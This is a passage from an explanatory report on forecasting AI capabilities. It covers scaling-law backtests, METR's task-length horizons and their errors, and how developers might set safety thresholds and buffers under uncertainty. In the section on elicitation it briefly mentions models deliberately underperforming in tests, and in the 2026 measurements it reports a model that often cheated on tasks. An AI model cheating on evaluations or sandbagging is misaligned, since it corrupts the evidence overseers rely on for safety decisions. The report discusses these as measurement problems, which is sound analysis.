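For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scored zero. They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics test GSM8K.

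They also compared direct forecasts with the two-step method from the first section, which predicts loss and then uses it to predict the score. The two-step forecasts missed by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average and the direct ones by 1.5, probably because the second step magnifies errors from the first. On one science test, a two-step curve fitted the smaller models' scores better than a direct curve with an adjustable break, but predicted the larger models' scores less accurately.

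These results cover less than one tenfold step, and *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* gives no prediction intervals, so coverage can't be measured. The fits also left out any model that scored less than five points above guessing, because low scores were too noisy. In the four-model example, that rule would discard the models that scored 2% and 4%, leaving too few to check whether the curve had the right shape.

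If we ignore the rule and fit the formula to all four models, it comes within about 0.6 points of every score and forecasts 30% at 10^27 operations. The other three curves gave 25%, 43% and 59%. The formula's success on ordinary benchmarks is a good reason to add it to the candidates, but no result in the example favours it over the others.

The approach resembles OpenAI's 2023 forecast for GPT-4, the best-known early attempt to predict a large model's ability. According to the Apple researchers, OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of smaller models' pass rates on HumanEval, a set of coding problems, and extrapolated it across a thousandfold gap in compute. The average followed a smooth trend, although the pass rate on an individual problem could fall as models grew. Like log odds, the logarithm is undefined for a score of zero, so the forecast covers only problems that small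 models sometimes solve.

Developers often want to know which of two training datasets will produce the better large model, which may not require predicting an exact score. To study this choice, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models for *DataDecide*, using 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether small models' results predicted which dataset would do better at the largest size.

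The simplest method was to train one small model on each dataset and pick the dataset whose model scored higher. With 150-million-parameter models, this method chose correctly for about 80% of pairs of datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight other methods fit a scaling law to several model sizes and compared the extrapolated scores, but none chose better for the same amount of compute.

Fitting a curve to each dataset adds errors that a direct comparison avoids. But a developer can't use a ranking to predict whether a model will cross a capability threshold, because that depends on how capable the model is, not on which model is better. For safety, the lesson of DataDecide is therefore that fitting curves added little. DataDecide also supports using continuous measures, as the earlier example of exact-match scoring suggested. On several benchmarks, Magnusson and colleagues could predict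 more than 80% of the choices between datasets with 0.01% of the large model's compute if they used the probability the small models gave the correct answer instead of the small models' accuracy.

Li and Liu used the same models for a backtest of actual scores. TabPFN was given results for models of up to 530 million parameters and predicted the larger models' average accuracy on ten tests. The error was 0.8 percentage points at 750 million parameters and 2.5 points at 1 billion. Nearly all of the error at 1 billion came from underestimation, with forecasts 2.4 points too low on average. Most models of that size scored higher than any model in the data TabPFN was given, and a method that learns from examples tends to forecast scores close to those in its data. In a forecast of a dangerous capability, that bias would make the next model look safer than it is.

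### The record for agents

Forecasts for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, have a much shorter record, though most tests of dangerous capabilities now involve agents. In 2025, a group of forecasters predicted scores on agent benchmarks in two steps. They used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which comes from head-to-head comparisons between models, and then used that rating to predict its scores. They backtested the method on 38 language models from a public leaderboard, but on ordinary tests rather than agent benchmarks.

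One paper predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and that general-purpose agents with little elicitation would solve 54%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved about 81%, so the higher forecast was about six points too high. The paper had warned that this forecast might be too low because it left out gains from longer thinking at test time. That omission may have partly offset another error that pushed the forecast up. One result can't show whether the method is reliable, but the 33-point gap between the two forecasts for the same date shows how much the predicted score depends on elicitation.

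The forecasts also covered Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Backtests that hold out the strongest models and report how often results fell within the predicted range are hard to find for hacking, and harder still for biological tasks. Apart from METR's time horizons, which track the length of task that agents can complete, almost all the public evidence comes from loss and ordinary benchmarks.

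### When the next model isn't a bigger copy

Delphi and the Apple ladder each followed a single recipe, with fixed rules for choosing each model's size, data and training settings from its compute. Frontier developers rarely keep the same recipe for the next generation, because improving it is one of the main ways they make progress. When the recipe changes, it becomes a variable that the trend leaves out. This is specification uncertainty, and more runs with the old recipe can't reduce it.

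Training data can matter a great deal even when the training method stays the same. When the Apple researchers replaced their mixture of web text, code and mathematics with C4, which contains only web text, the models' scores on code and mathematics fell to the level of guessing. A developer who used small models trained on C4 to forecast the results of a large model trained on the richer mixture would predict almost no coding ability. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) compared 92 open models in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* and note that smaller models with well-chosen data or a different architecture sometimes beat larger ones trained on more tokens.

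Li and Liu found that size accounted for 97.6% of the variation in loss across all the DataDecide models, but among models of the same size, the training dataset accounted for 99.2% of it. TabPFN's average error in predicting the largest models' final loss was 0.018 when its inputs included each model's dataset and 0.112 when they didn't. Smaller models had also been trained on every dataset in the test, so even the lower error doesn't apply to a new dataset.

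Forecasting abilities from loss doesn't solve the problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on the finding that models with equal loss have similar abilities, but this finding holds only if the pretraining data stay the same. The comparison also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in conversation. At a given loss on ordinary web text, the RedPajama models did better. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models did better.

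Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between pretraining compute and ability. A trend fitted to models like GPT-4o would not account for the reinforcement learning that made o3 so much more capable at almost the same pretraining loss. Using total compute instead doesn't fix this, because an operation used for reinforcement learning may not improve a given ability by the same amount as one used for pretraining.

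Models can also use more computation when they answer, by thinking for longer or making several attempts. The Apple researchers measured the effect of repeated attempts on coding problems. With Q as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, they fitted

log(−log Q) = log A + α·log C + β·log k + δ·log C·log k

The last term multiplies training compute by the number of attempts. Collecting the terms that contain log C gives a slope of α + δ·log k, so changing the number of attempts changes both the slope and the height of the trend in training compute. In the reported results, extra attempts gave a larger benefit to models trained with more compute. If longer thinking works in a similar way, a forecaster who measures its benefit on a small model will underestimate the benefit for a large one.

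In the four-model example, suppose a new training method raises the 10^25 model's score by 0.9 logits, from 15% to 30%. The gain might be the same at every size, or it might be zero at 10^22 and grow by 0.3 logits with each tenfold increase in compute. The table uses the plain logistic curve.

| Training method | 10^22 (%) | 10^25 (%) | 10^27 forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 | 15 | 43 |
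| New, with the same gain at every size | 5 | 30 | 65 |
| New, with a gain that grows with size | 2 | 30 | 77 |

A forecaster who ignores the new method predicts 43%. One who tests it only on the largest existing model learns that 43% is too low, but can't tell whether to forecast 65% or 77%. Also testing it on the smallest model would help, but out of 200 tasks that model would solve about 4 in one case and 10 in the other, so the developer would want more tasks or several runs. This is practical for post-training methods because the developer can reuse the old pretrained models.

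Like the change in test instructions described earlier, better elicitation can break a trend. If evaluators improve their tools between generations, they have to retest the old models with the new tools, or the forecast will be off by however much the new tools raise scores. Any such comparison also assumes that no model deliberately underperformed in tests, since that would corrupt the data behind the forecast.

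### Using general capability as the measure of scale

Observational scaling laws repair part of this by replacing compute with one or a few general capability scores, like those in the first section. Researchers calculate these for many existing models from published results, then relate them to the score they want to predict. The idea is that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but that the same capability leads to about the same score in every family. With a single capability number S, for a model in family f, this gives

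S = a_f + b_f·log C

log(p / (1 − p)) = c + d·S

Here p is the pass rate on the target test. The first equation has separate values of a and b for each family. The second uses the same c and d for every family, so researchers can fit it to models from many developers without knowing how much compute each model used.

Suppose two models built with an old recipe have capability scores of 100 and 110, and solve 8% and 15% of a set of hacking tasks. A new reasoning model used the same training compute as the weaker one but has a capability score of 120. A trend in compute would predict that it solves 8%. The second equation predicts about 26%, because every ten points of capability add 0.71 logits. The change of recipe would break the compute trend, but the second equation accounts for it through the higher capability score.

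Delphi's forecasts of test scores use a version of this. Marin first predicts a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, from the compute of its own models. It then converts that measure into accuracy using an S-curve fitted to other developers' models. The outside models are necessary because Delphi's own accuracy stays near the level of guessing below about 10^21 operations, even while the underlying probabilities improve, so the ladder contains almost no information about the second step. Delphi's well-known 0.2% error was for loss and doesn't include the error that this conversion adds.

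The method has two weaknesses. First, a developer can't measure the general capability of a model that doesn't exist yet, and has to forecast it from either the first equation, with few models from the new family to estimate a and b, or a trend in release dates, which can speed up without warning. The change of recipe still makes this step uncertain. The method does improve the step from general capability to the dangerous capability, which a developer can check on any model already released.

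That step fails if a new recipe changes how much the target ability improves for a given gain in general capability. Reinforcement learning on mathematics might raise a model's general score without making it much better at breaking into networks, so the forecast would be too high. Training on realistic software tasks might improve its hacking more than its general score, so the forecast would be too low, which is the more dangerous error. Using several capability numbers instead of one, like the four abilities that Cai and colleagues estimated, reduces the problem if one of them tracks the skill that the target needs. But that skill may have always varied together with the others in the older models, and then we can't tell from their scores how much it matters.

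A developer can check for this failure before training the large model. It can train a small model with the new recipe, measure its general capability, and see whether its score on the target test lies on the curve fitted to older models. If the small model solves 20% of the tasks when the curve predicts 10% for its capability, the curve does not hold for this recipe. The developer would then need to train a model of at least one other size to learn whether the gap grows with size, and both models would have to be strong enough to solve some of the tasks.

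## What does the record of AI task length show about the three kinds?

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. It publishes its data and analysis code, and several outsiders have fitted other curves to the results. METR's data is therefore the only public record of agents from which we can roughly estimate the size of all three kinds of uncertainty.

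METR's trend, however, is measured against release date, not model size or training compute, so it combines growth in compute with changes in data, training methods and tools. Extending the trend therefore predicts what the best available model will do by a certain date if all of this continues at the same pace. A developer can't use it to predict the effect of ten times more compute. The models also come from different companies, so their scatter around the trend doesn't measure how much results would vary if one model were retrained.

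### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), with 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number to 228, in about 80 families of similar tasks. The tasks take people from a second to about 30 hours, and most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without usable times, it relies mainly on estimates.

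Each AI model usually attempts every task eight times, according to a March 2026 note for METR by the statistician Alexander Barry. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

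METR calculates its confidence intervals with a three-layer bootstrap. It resamples task families, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts at each chosen task, and refits the curve each time. Resampling whole families accounts for the similarity of the tasks within them.

### How much chance between attempts matters

The bootstrap interval combines process uncertainty from the attempts with inference uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The attempts contribute little. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks and made eight attempts at every task, random variation between attempts would account for about 6% of the variance in its average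 score, and differences between tasks for the other 94%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI models. Of the sets of repeated attempts, 83% were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and success depended only on a task's length.

METR also came close to testing the effect of chance directly when it moved to new testing software and retested five models on its original tasks. Their horizons changed by 5% to 35%. These changes probably overstate the effect of chance, because two of the five models did significantly worse with the new software.

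These figures don't include the other part of process uncertainty, the variation between training runs, because nobody has trained GPT-5 a second time from scratch and had METR test the result. Any effect of luck in training is part of the scatter around the trend, mixed with the effects of differences between developers' methods.

### The larger sources of error

Barry's note estimates how much other choices affect the horizons of recent models. The table adds the retest and assigns each source to a kind of uncertainty.

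| Source of error | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retesting on the same tasks | 5–35%, partly from new software | – | Process |
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | – | Mostly inference |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher | Specification |
| Errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower (range 0–60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (range 0–50%) | Inference and specification |
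| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% | Often lower | Inference, perhaps specification |

Barry considers the choice of tasks the most important. It matters most for the strongest models, because they pass nearly all the tasks, leaving few that show where they fail. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the model solved some of the suite's hardest tasks, so METR had trouble putting an upper limit on its ability.

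Adding more tasks of the same kind reduces inference uncertainty, as expected. *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023, from 165 days to 131. This is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept 155 of the original 170. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, part of the change is specification uncertainty about which pool of tasks the trend should describe.

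### Why better results can lower a horizon

The shape of the success curve also distorts the horizon estimates. A steep logistic curve implies that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but AI models do occasionally fail trivial ones. Those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. This shortens the 80% horizon and, because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve, lengthens the 50% horizon.

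Barry showed this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

He also tried about ten other curves and fitting methods, and compared them by leaving out each family of tasks in turn and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI model predicted best, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also found that sharing the steepness improved predictions. This is good evidence for preferring that curve within the suite's range, but the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the test can't check the curve beyond that point.

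Nguyen and Fithian then allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller gain than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps on METR's plot. The correction mainly affects older models, and the different curves nearly coincide for the strongest ones. But difficulty could level off again for tasks longer than 30 hours, in which case the horizon could rise sharply with little real improvement. If difficulty instead climbs steeply in that range, real progress would hardly change the horizon.

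### Errors in the human times

METR's task lengths are rough. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true value, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

These errors probably make the strongest models' 50% horizons too long, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times were too high. Barry estimated the bias by adding more random errors to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. He calls the result very uncertain. As a simpler check, he capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

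Timing more people would reduce the errors in the recorded times, so those errors are partly a matter of inference. Treating the recorded times as exact is a specification mistake, and testing AI models on more tasks with equally inaccurate times wouldn't correct it.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through the whole analysis. The intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every 4.3 months, that would shift the date at which they reach any given length by only about five months.

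An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the estimated doubling time. This could have happened if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, whose faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

### The public tasks

About 15% of the tasks are public, so they could have been in an AI model's training data. Excluding the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from a few AI research tasks in a set called RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones.

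Barry suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can matter, which would make it inference uncertainty. But the goal in RE-Bench tasks is the best possible result rather than a single correct answer, and Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at such work. If that explains the drop, the curve is missing a variable for the type of task, and adding more tasks in the same mix would not reveal the problem.

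### Four trajectories through the same results

All of this concerns the horizons of existing models. A forecast also needs a curve for how ability changes over time. Jonas Moss (2026) compared four such curves in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

Moss used item response theory, which gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

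The number a measures how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones. A task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, plus a random deviation for each task. Ability follows a curve over release dates, plus a random deviation for each AI model. The four curves were a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. If ability rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially with a fixed doubling time, which Moss estimated at 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). Under the fitted quadratic and power law, the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

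The four curves fit the data almost equally well. Moss scored each on how well it predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about six points. The average squared error of the predicted pass probabilities, another version of the Brier score, was about 0.067 for all four. Always predicting 50% would give 0.25. The table shows when each curve reaches 50% horizons of one month and 125 years. Moss links the 125-year horizon to the AI Futures group's forecasts of automated coding.

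| Trajectory | One month: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

We can apply the earlier variance formula to these dates if we weight the first three curves equally and treat each interval as roughly bell-shaped. Differences between the curves then account for about 47% of the variance in the one-month date and 62% of the variance in the 125-year date. The rest is mainly inference uncertainty, so specification uncertainty grows faster than inference uncertainty as the forecast extends further. These shares leave out the saturating curve, which gives no date to average. Moss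 also warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

### How long is an 80% horizon?

Moss also claimed that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. The claim depends on distinguishing two meanings of "80% success". The typical horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of passing a randomly chosen task of that length.

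Suppose three tasks take people equally long, and a model has an 80% chance of passing the one of middle difficulty. If the other two are 3 logits harder and 3 logits easier, its chances on them are 17% and 99%, and the average across all three is only 65%. The average drops because the model's chance is 63 points lower on the harder task but only 19 points higher on the easier one, since a chance of 80% can rise by at most 20 points. To pass 80% of randomly chosen tasks, the model would need shorter ones. At 50%, the gains and losses cancel, so the two definitions give the same task length.

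The gap is large in Moss's fit because tasks of the same length differ so much. A task one standard deviation harder than average is as difficult as a normal task nearly five times as long. These are the mean dates for the 80% horizons:

| Trajectory | One month, typical | One month, marginal | 125 years, typical | 125 years, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Feb 2029 | Oct 2030 | Dec 2032 | Aug 2034 |
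| Quadratic | Feb 2028 | Jan 2029 | Feb 2030 | Dec 2030 |
| Power law | Apr 2028 | Jun 2029 | Sep 2030 | Sep 2031 |

Switching from typical to marginal delays the dates by 10 to 20 months. Switching from the quadratic to the linear curve delays the marginal 125-year date by 44 months.

METR's Thomas Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. It fits one curve to every attempt at every task, so the hard tasks at each length already lower the curve. For the newest model in Moss's first version, which Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, Moss estimated a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of 5 minutes, while METR estimated 42 minutes.

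Barry agreed with Kwa about METR's method and with Moss that the marginal horizon is the right target. But his Bayesian analysis gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were far shorter. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Barry's analysis used only tasks that people had completed while being timed.

Moss withdrew the statement that METR measures the typical horizon, but he also doubted that it measures the marginal one. He expected the gap between the two horizons to shrink if someone modelled the human times properly. The tenfold claim therefore looks too strong, though we can't determine the right figure from the data.

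### Can older results choose between the curves?

Kwa also pointed out that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that the linear curve and a power law that bends only slightly upwards would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted all four curves to the combined data, and their predictive scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. But the older results also showed a kink in the trend that none of the smooth curves followed well. Moss would have liked to try two straight lines with a break around the release of OpenAI's o1, the kind of broken trend that Caballero and colleagues studied.

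METR prefers an exponential trend partly because it fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no slowdown. But it acknowledges that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, and that small differences in the data can then greatly change the estimated ceiling. The lack of a slowdown so far is therefore weak evidence about when one might come.

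### What the 2026 measurements add

The newest model in Moss's data was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so results from 2026 offer a test. Opus 4.6 arrived in February with its 12-hour horizon, up from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier. Claude Mythos Preview followed in the spring with a horizon of at least 16 hours. By then METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and The Decoder reported that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long.

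In June, the results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed how poorly the suite now measured the strongest models. The model often cheated, which METR normally counts as failure. Under that rule, METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, over twenty times as long. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. More attempts at the same tasks would not have settled which scoring rule to use, because that is a question of specification.

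METR replaced the plot in November, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. The update added much longer tasks, and the trend still looks exponential, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

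The new doubling time, about 110 days (3.6 months), is slightly shorter than the 3.7 to 5.1 months Moss gave for the linear curve. This difference doesn't clearly favour the accelerating curves, because a doubling time also depends on the task suite and the starting year. *Time Horizon 1.1* gave 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, and the new figure falls between them.

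We also can't tell from the horizons themselves whether growth is exponential or faster. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5 hours in November 2025, a fixed doubling time of 4.3 months gives about 35 hours a year later. If the doubling time had instead shortened steadily to 3.6 months over the year, the result would be about 42 hours. Both fit "about a work week", and a measurement that is uncertain by a factor of two could not separate them even if the suite had stayed the same. The newest results make an early ceiling less likely, but they barely help distinguish exponential from faster growth, a difference that moves the 125-year date by two and a half years.

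Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The older, slower trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. A work week is about 40 hours, so the outcome is close to the top of her range. A well-calibrated forecaster should see a result that high about one time in five, so this result alone doesn't show that her range was too narrow.

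The November update also included work that a program can't easily score. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had earlier found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. It had also found that on video understanding, the time a person needed was a poor guide to whether an AI model would succeed. A developer worried about a capability that depends on judgement would therefore need a separate trend for it, and METR has only just begun to collect the results needed to fit one.

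## How should a safety decision allow for the uncertainty that remains?

Suppose the developer in the four-model example has to decide whether to tighten its security before training the model at 10^27 operations. Its capability threshold is a pass rate of 50%. The logistic curve's forecast of 43% is below that, but the forecast alone isn't enough to justify training without tighter security. The developer also needs to know how likely the model is to cross the threshold, and how bad it would be to tighten security unnecessarily or fail to tighten it when needed.

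### From a forecast to a decision

The developer can make two errors. It can take precautions for a model that turns out to be below the threshold, which wastes time and money, or it can skip them for a model that crosses it. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed crossing and p the chance that the model crosses. If the precautions would prevent the harm completely, taking them has the lower expected cost when

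p·M > (1 − p)·F, which is the same as p > F/(F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should act when p is above 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 9%.

We can find p for each of the three curves by combining the error in fitting the curve to 200 tasks per model with the assumed variation of 0.3 logits between training runs. As before, we assume the four existing models are typical of their sizes, and the threshold applies to the whole pool of tasks.

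| Curve | Forecast at 10^27 (%) | Chance of crossing 50% (%) | Precautions pay if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped logistic | 25 | 0 | (never) |
| Logistic | 43 | 29 | 2.4 false alarms |
| Power law | 59 | 65 | 0.5 false alarms |
| Equal-weight average | 42 | 31 | 2.2 false alarms |

The capped curve gives zero because it assumes no model can solve more than 30% of the tasks. The power law's forecast is well above the threshold, but it gives only 65% because its fitting error at 10^27 is more than twice the logistic curve's in percentage points.

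### Acting on the upper bound

A developer who is unwilling to put a number on how bad a catastrophe would be can use a simpler rule and act whenever the upper end of a 95% interval is above the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on anyone claiming that the model is safe. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends similar reasoning for experiments on whether AI helps people do harm. A small experiment can easily fail to find a significant effect, so a claim of safety should require evidence that the effect lies within limits chosen in advance. The paper also recommends experiments large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

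The rule implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. There is a 2.5% chance of a result above the upper end of a 95% interval, so a developer who acts at that point treats a miss as 39 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be too low for a biological weapon and too high for minor fraud.

A more serious weakness is that the interval usually assumes one functional form. The results from the four existing models fit both the logistic curve and the capped curve. With the logistic curve, the interval for the new model runs from about 21% to 68%, so the developer should act, but with the capped curve it cannot extend above 30%, so the developer should go ahead.

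Better testing can even make the decision worse. Testing on ten times as many tasks narrowed the logistic curve's interval for the expected pass rate to 36–49%, just below the threshold. A developer who used that interval would now skip the precautions, even though the power law still fitted the data and forecast 59%. Including variation between training runs would raise the upper end to about 59%, but it would cover the power law's forecast only by coincidence, because the calculation still assumes that the logistic curve is correct.

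### Choosing between the three curves, or not choosing

Averaging the curves with equal weights gives a 31% chance of crossing. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, this is far above the break-even point of 9%, and moderate changes to the weights don't affect the decision. A forecaster who puts 80% on the plain logistic curve and 10% on each of the others gets 30%. But one who puts 80% on the capped curve gets about 9%, where acting and not acting are about equally good. The developer therefore needs to settle whether there is strong evidence for a low ceiling, but not the exact weights.

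A developer can avoid assigning weights to the curves by acting on the worst plausible one. The developer then plans as if the power law were right, and takes precautions unless a miss would be less than about half as bad as a false alarm. This is reasonable when the burden of precautions is small compared with the harm. However, the decision then depends entirely on which curves the developer considers plausible. A developer who accepted every curve that jumps just beyond the largest existing model would take the most burdensome precautions every time.

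The developer could also pay for another measurement before deciding. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 10. Under the equal-weight average, the expected cost is 3.1 units without the precautions and 0.69 with them. Suppose also that a new measurement could show for certain whether the capped curve is right. There is a one-third chance that it is, in which case the developer can safely skip the precautions and save 1 unit. Otherwise the developer still takes them, because the other two curves give chances of 29% and 65%. The measurement lowers the expected cost from 0.69 to 0.35, so it is worth at most a third of the cost of a false alarm.

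When a miss is this much worse than a false alarm, finding out whether the logistic curve or the power law is right would not change the decision. If a miss were only as bad as a false alarm, the break-even point would be 50%, and the difference between those two curves would matter most.

A training run at 10^26 operations would be worth less than this limit. Its result could vary by as much as the gap between the capped and logistic curves, so one run wouldn't show for certain which curve is right. The run could also cross the threshold itself, with a probability of about 1% under the logistic curve and 5% under the power law. The test with human experts described earlier would cost far less, but it could rule out only a ceiling caused by the tasks themselves.

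### How large should a safety buffer be?

Developers often leave a safety buffer by acting at a test score below the capability threshold. The buffer has to cover any improvement that could happen before the next test, so developers that test less often need a larger one.

The first versions of the largest developers' safety frameworks set testing intervals in terms of effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at least every doubling of effective compute, and Anthropic's 2023 policy called for them at every fourfold increase. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It also designed "early warning evaluations" with a buffer. Under the 2025 version of its framework, a model that reaches the alert threshold on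 these evaluations might reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing.

Each interval was a single number, with no stated chance that a model would cross a threshold between tests. For the four-model example, the table gives the score at which the developer would have to raise the alarm to catch a model before it passes 50%. The last column lowers that score to keep the chance of a model crossing without an alarm at 2.5%, allowing for luck in both training runs and for the error from using 200 test tasks. This calculation assumes that the logistic curve's slope is known exactly.

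| Increase in compute before next test | Alarm level, logistic (%) | Alarm level, power law (%) | Logistic, allowing for chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 45 | 41 | 25 |
| 4 times | 39 | 33 | 21 |
| 6 times | 36 | 30 | 19 |
| 100 times | 19 | 13 | 8 |

When the interval between tests is short, most of the buffer allows for chance rather than growth. Testing more often therefore helps less than the first two columns suggest, unless the developer also makes each test more precise. For the planned hundredfold jump, the alarm should go off at 8%, but the largest existing model already scores 15%.

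Measuring the interval in ordinary compute would miss improvements in training methods. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in December that it had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Effective compute is meant to account for such improvements, but a developer can estimate how much a new method contributes only after trying it. The buffer then depends on a quantity that is uncertain for the next model.

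### What the frameworks say about uncertainty

A developer using the break-even rule must state how much risk it will accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

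The frameworks have also changed quickly. Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year, and by July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, the third new version since late April. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A forecast that a model will stay below a threshold has to specify the version of that threshold, and may need redoing when the wording changes.

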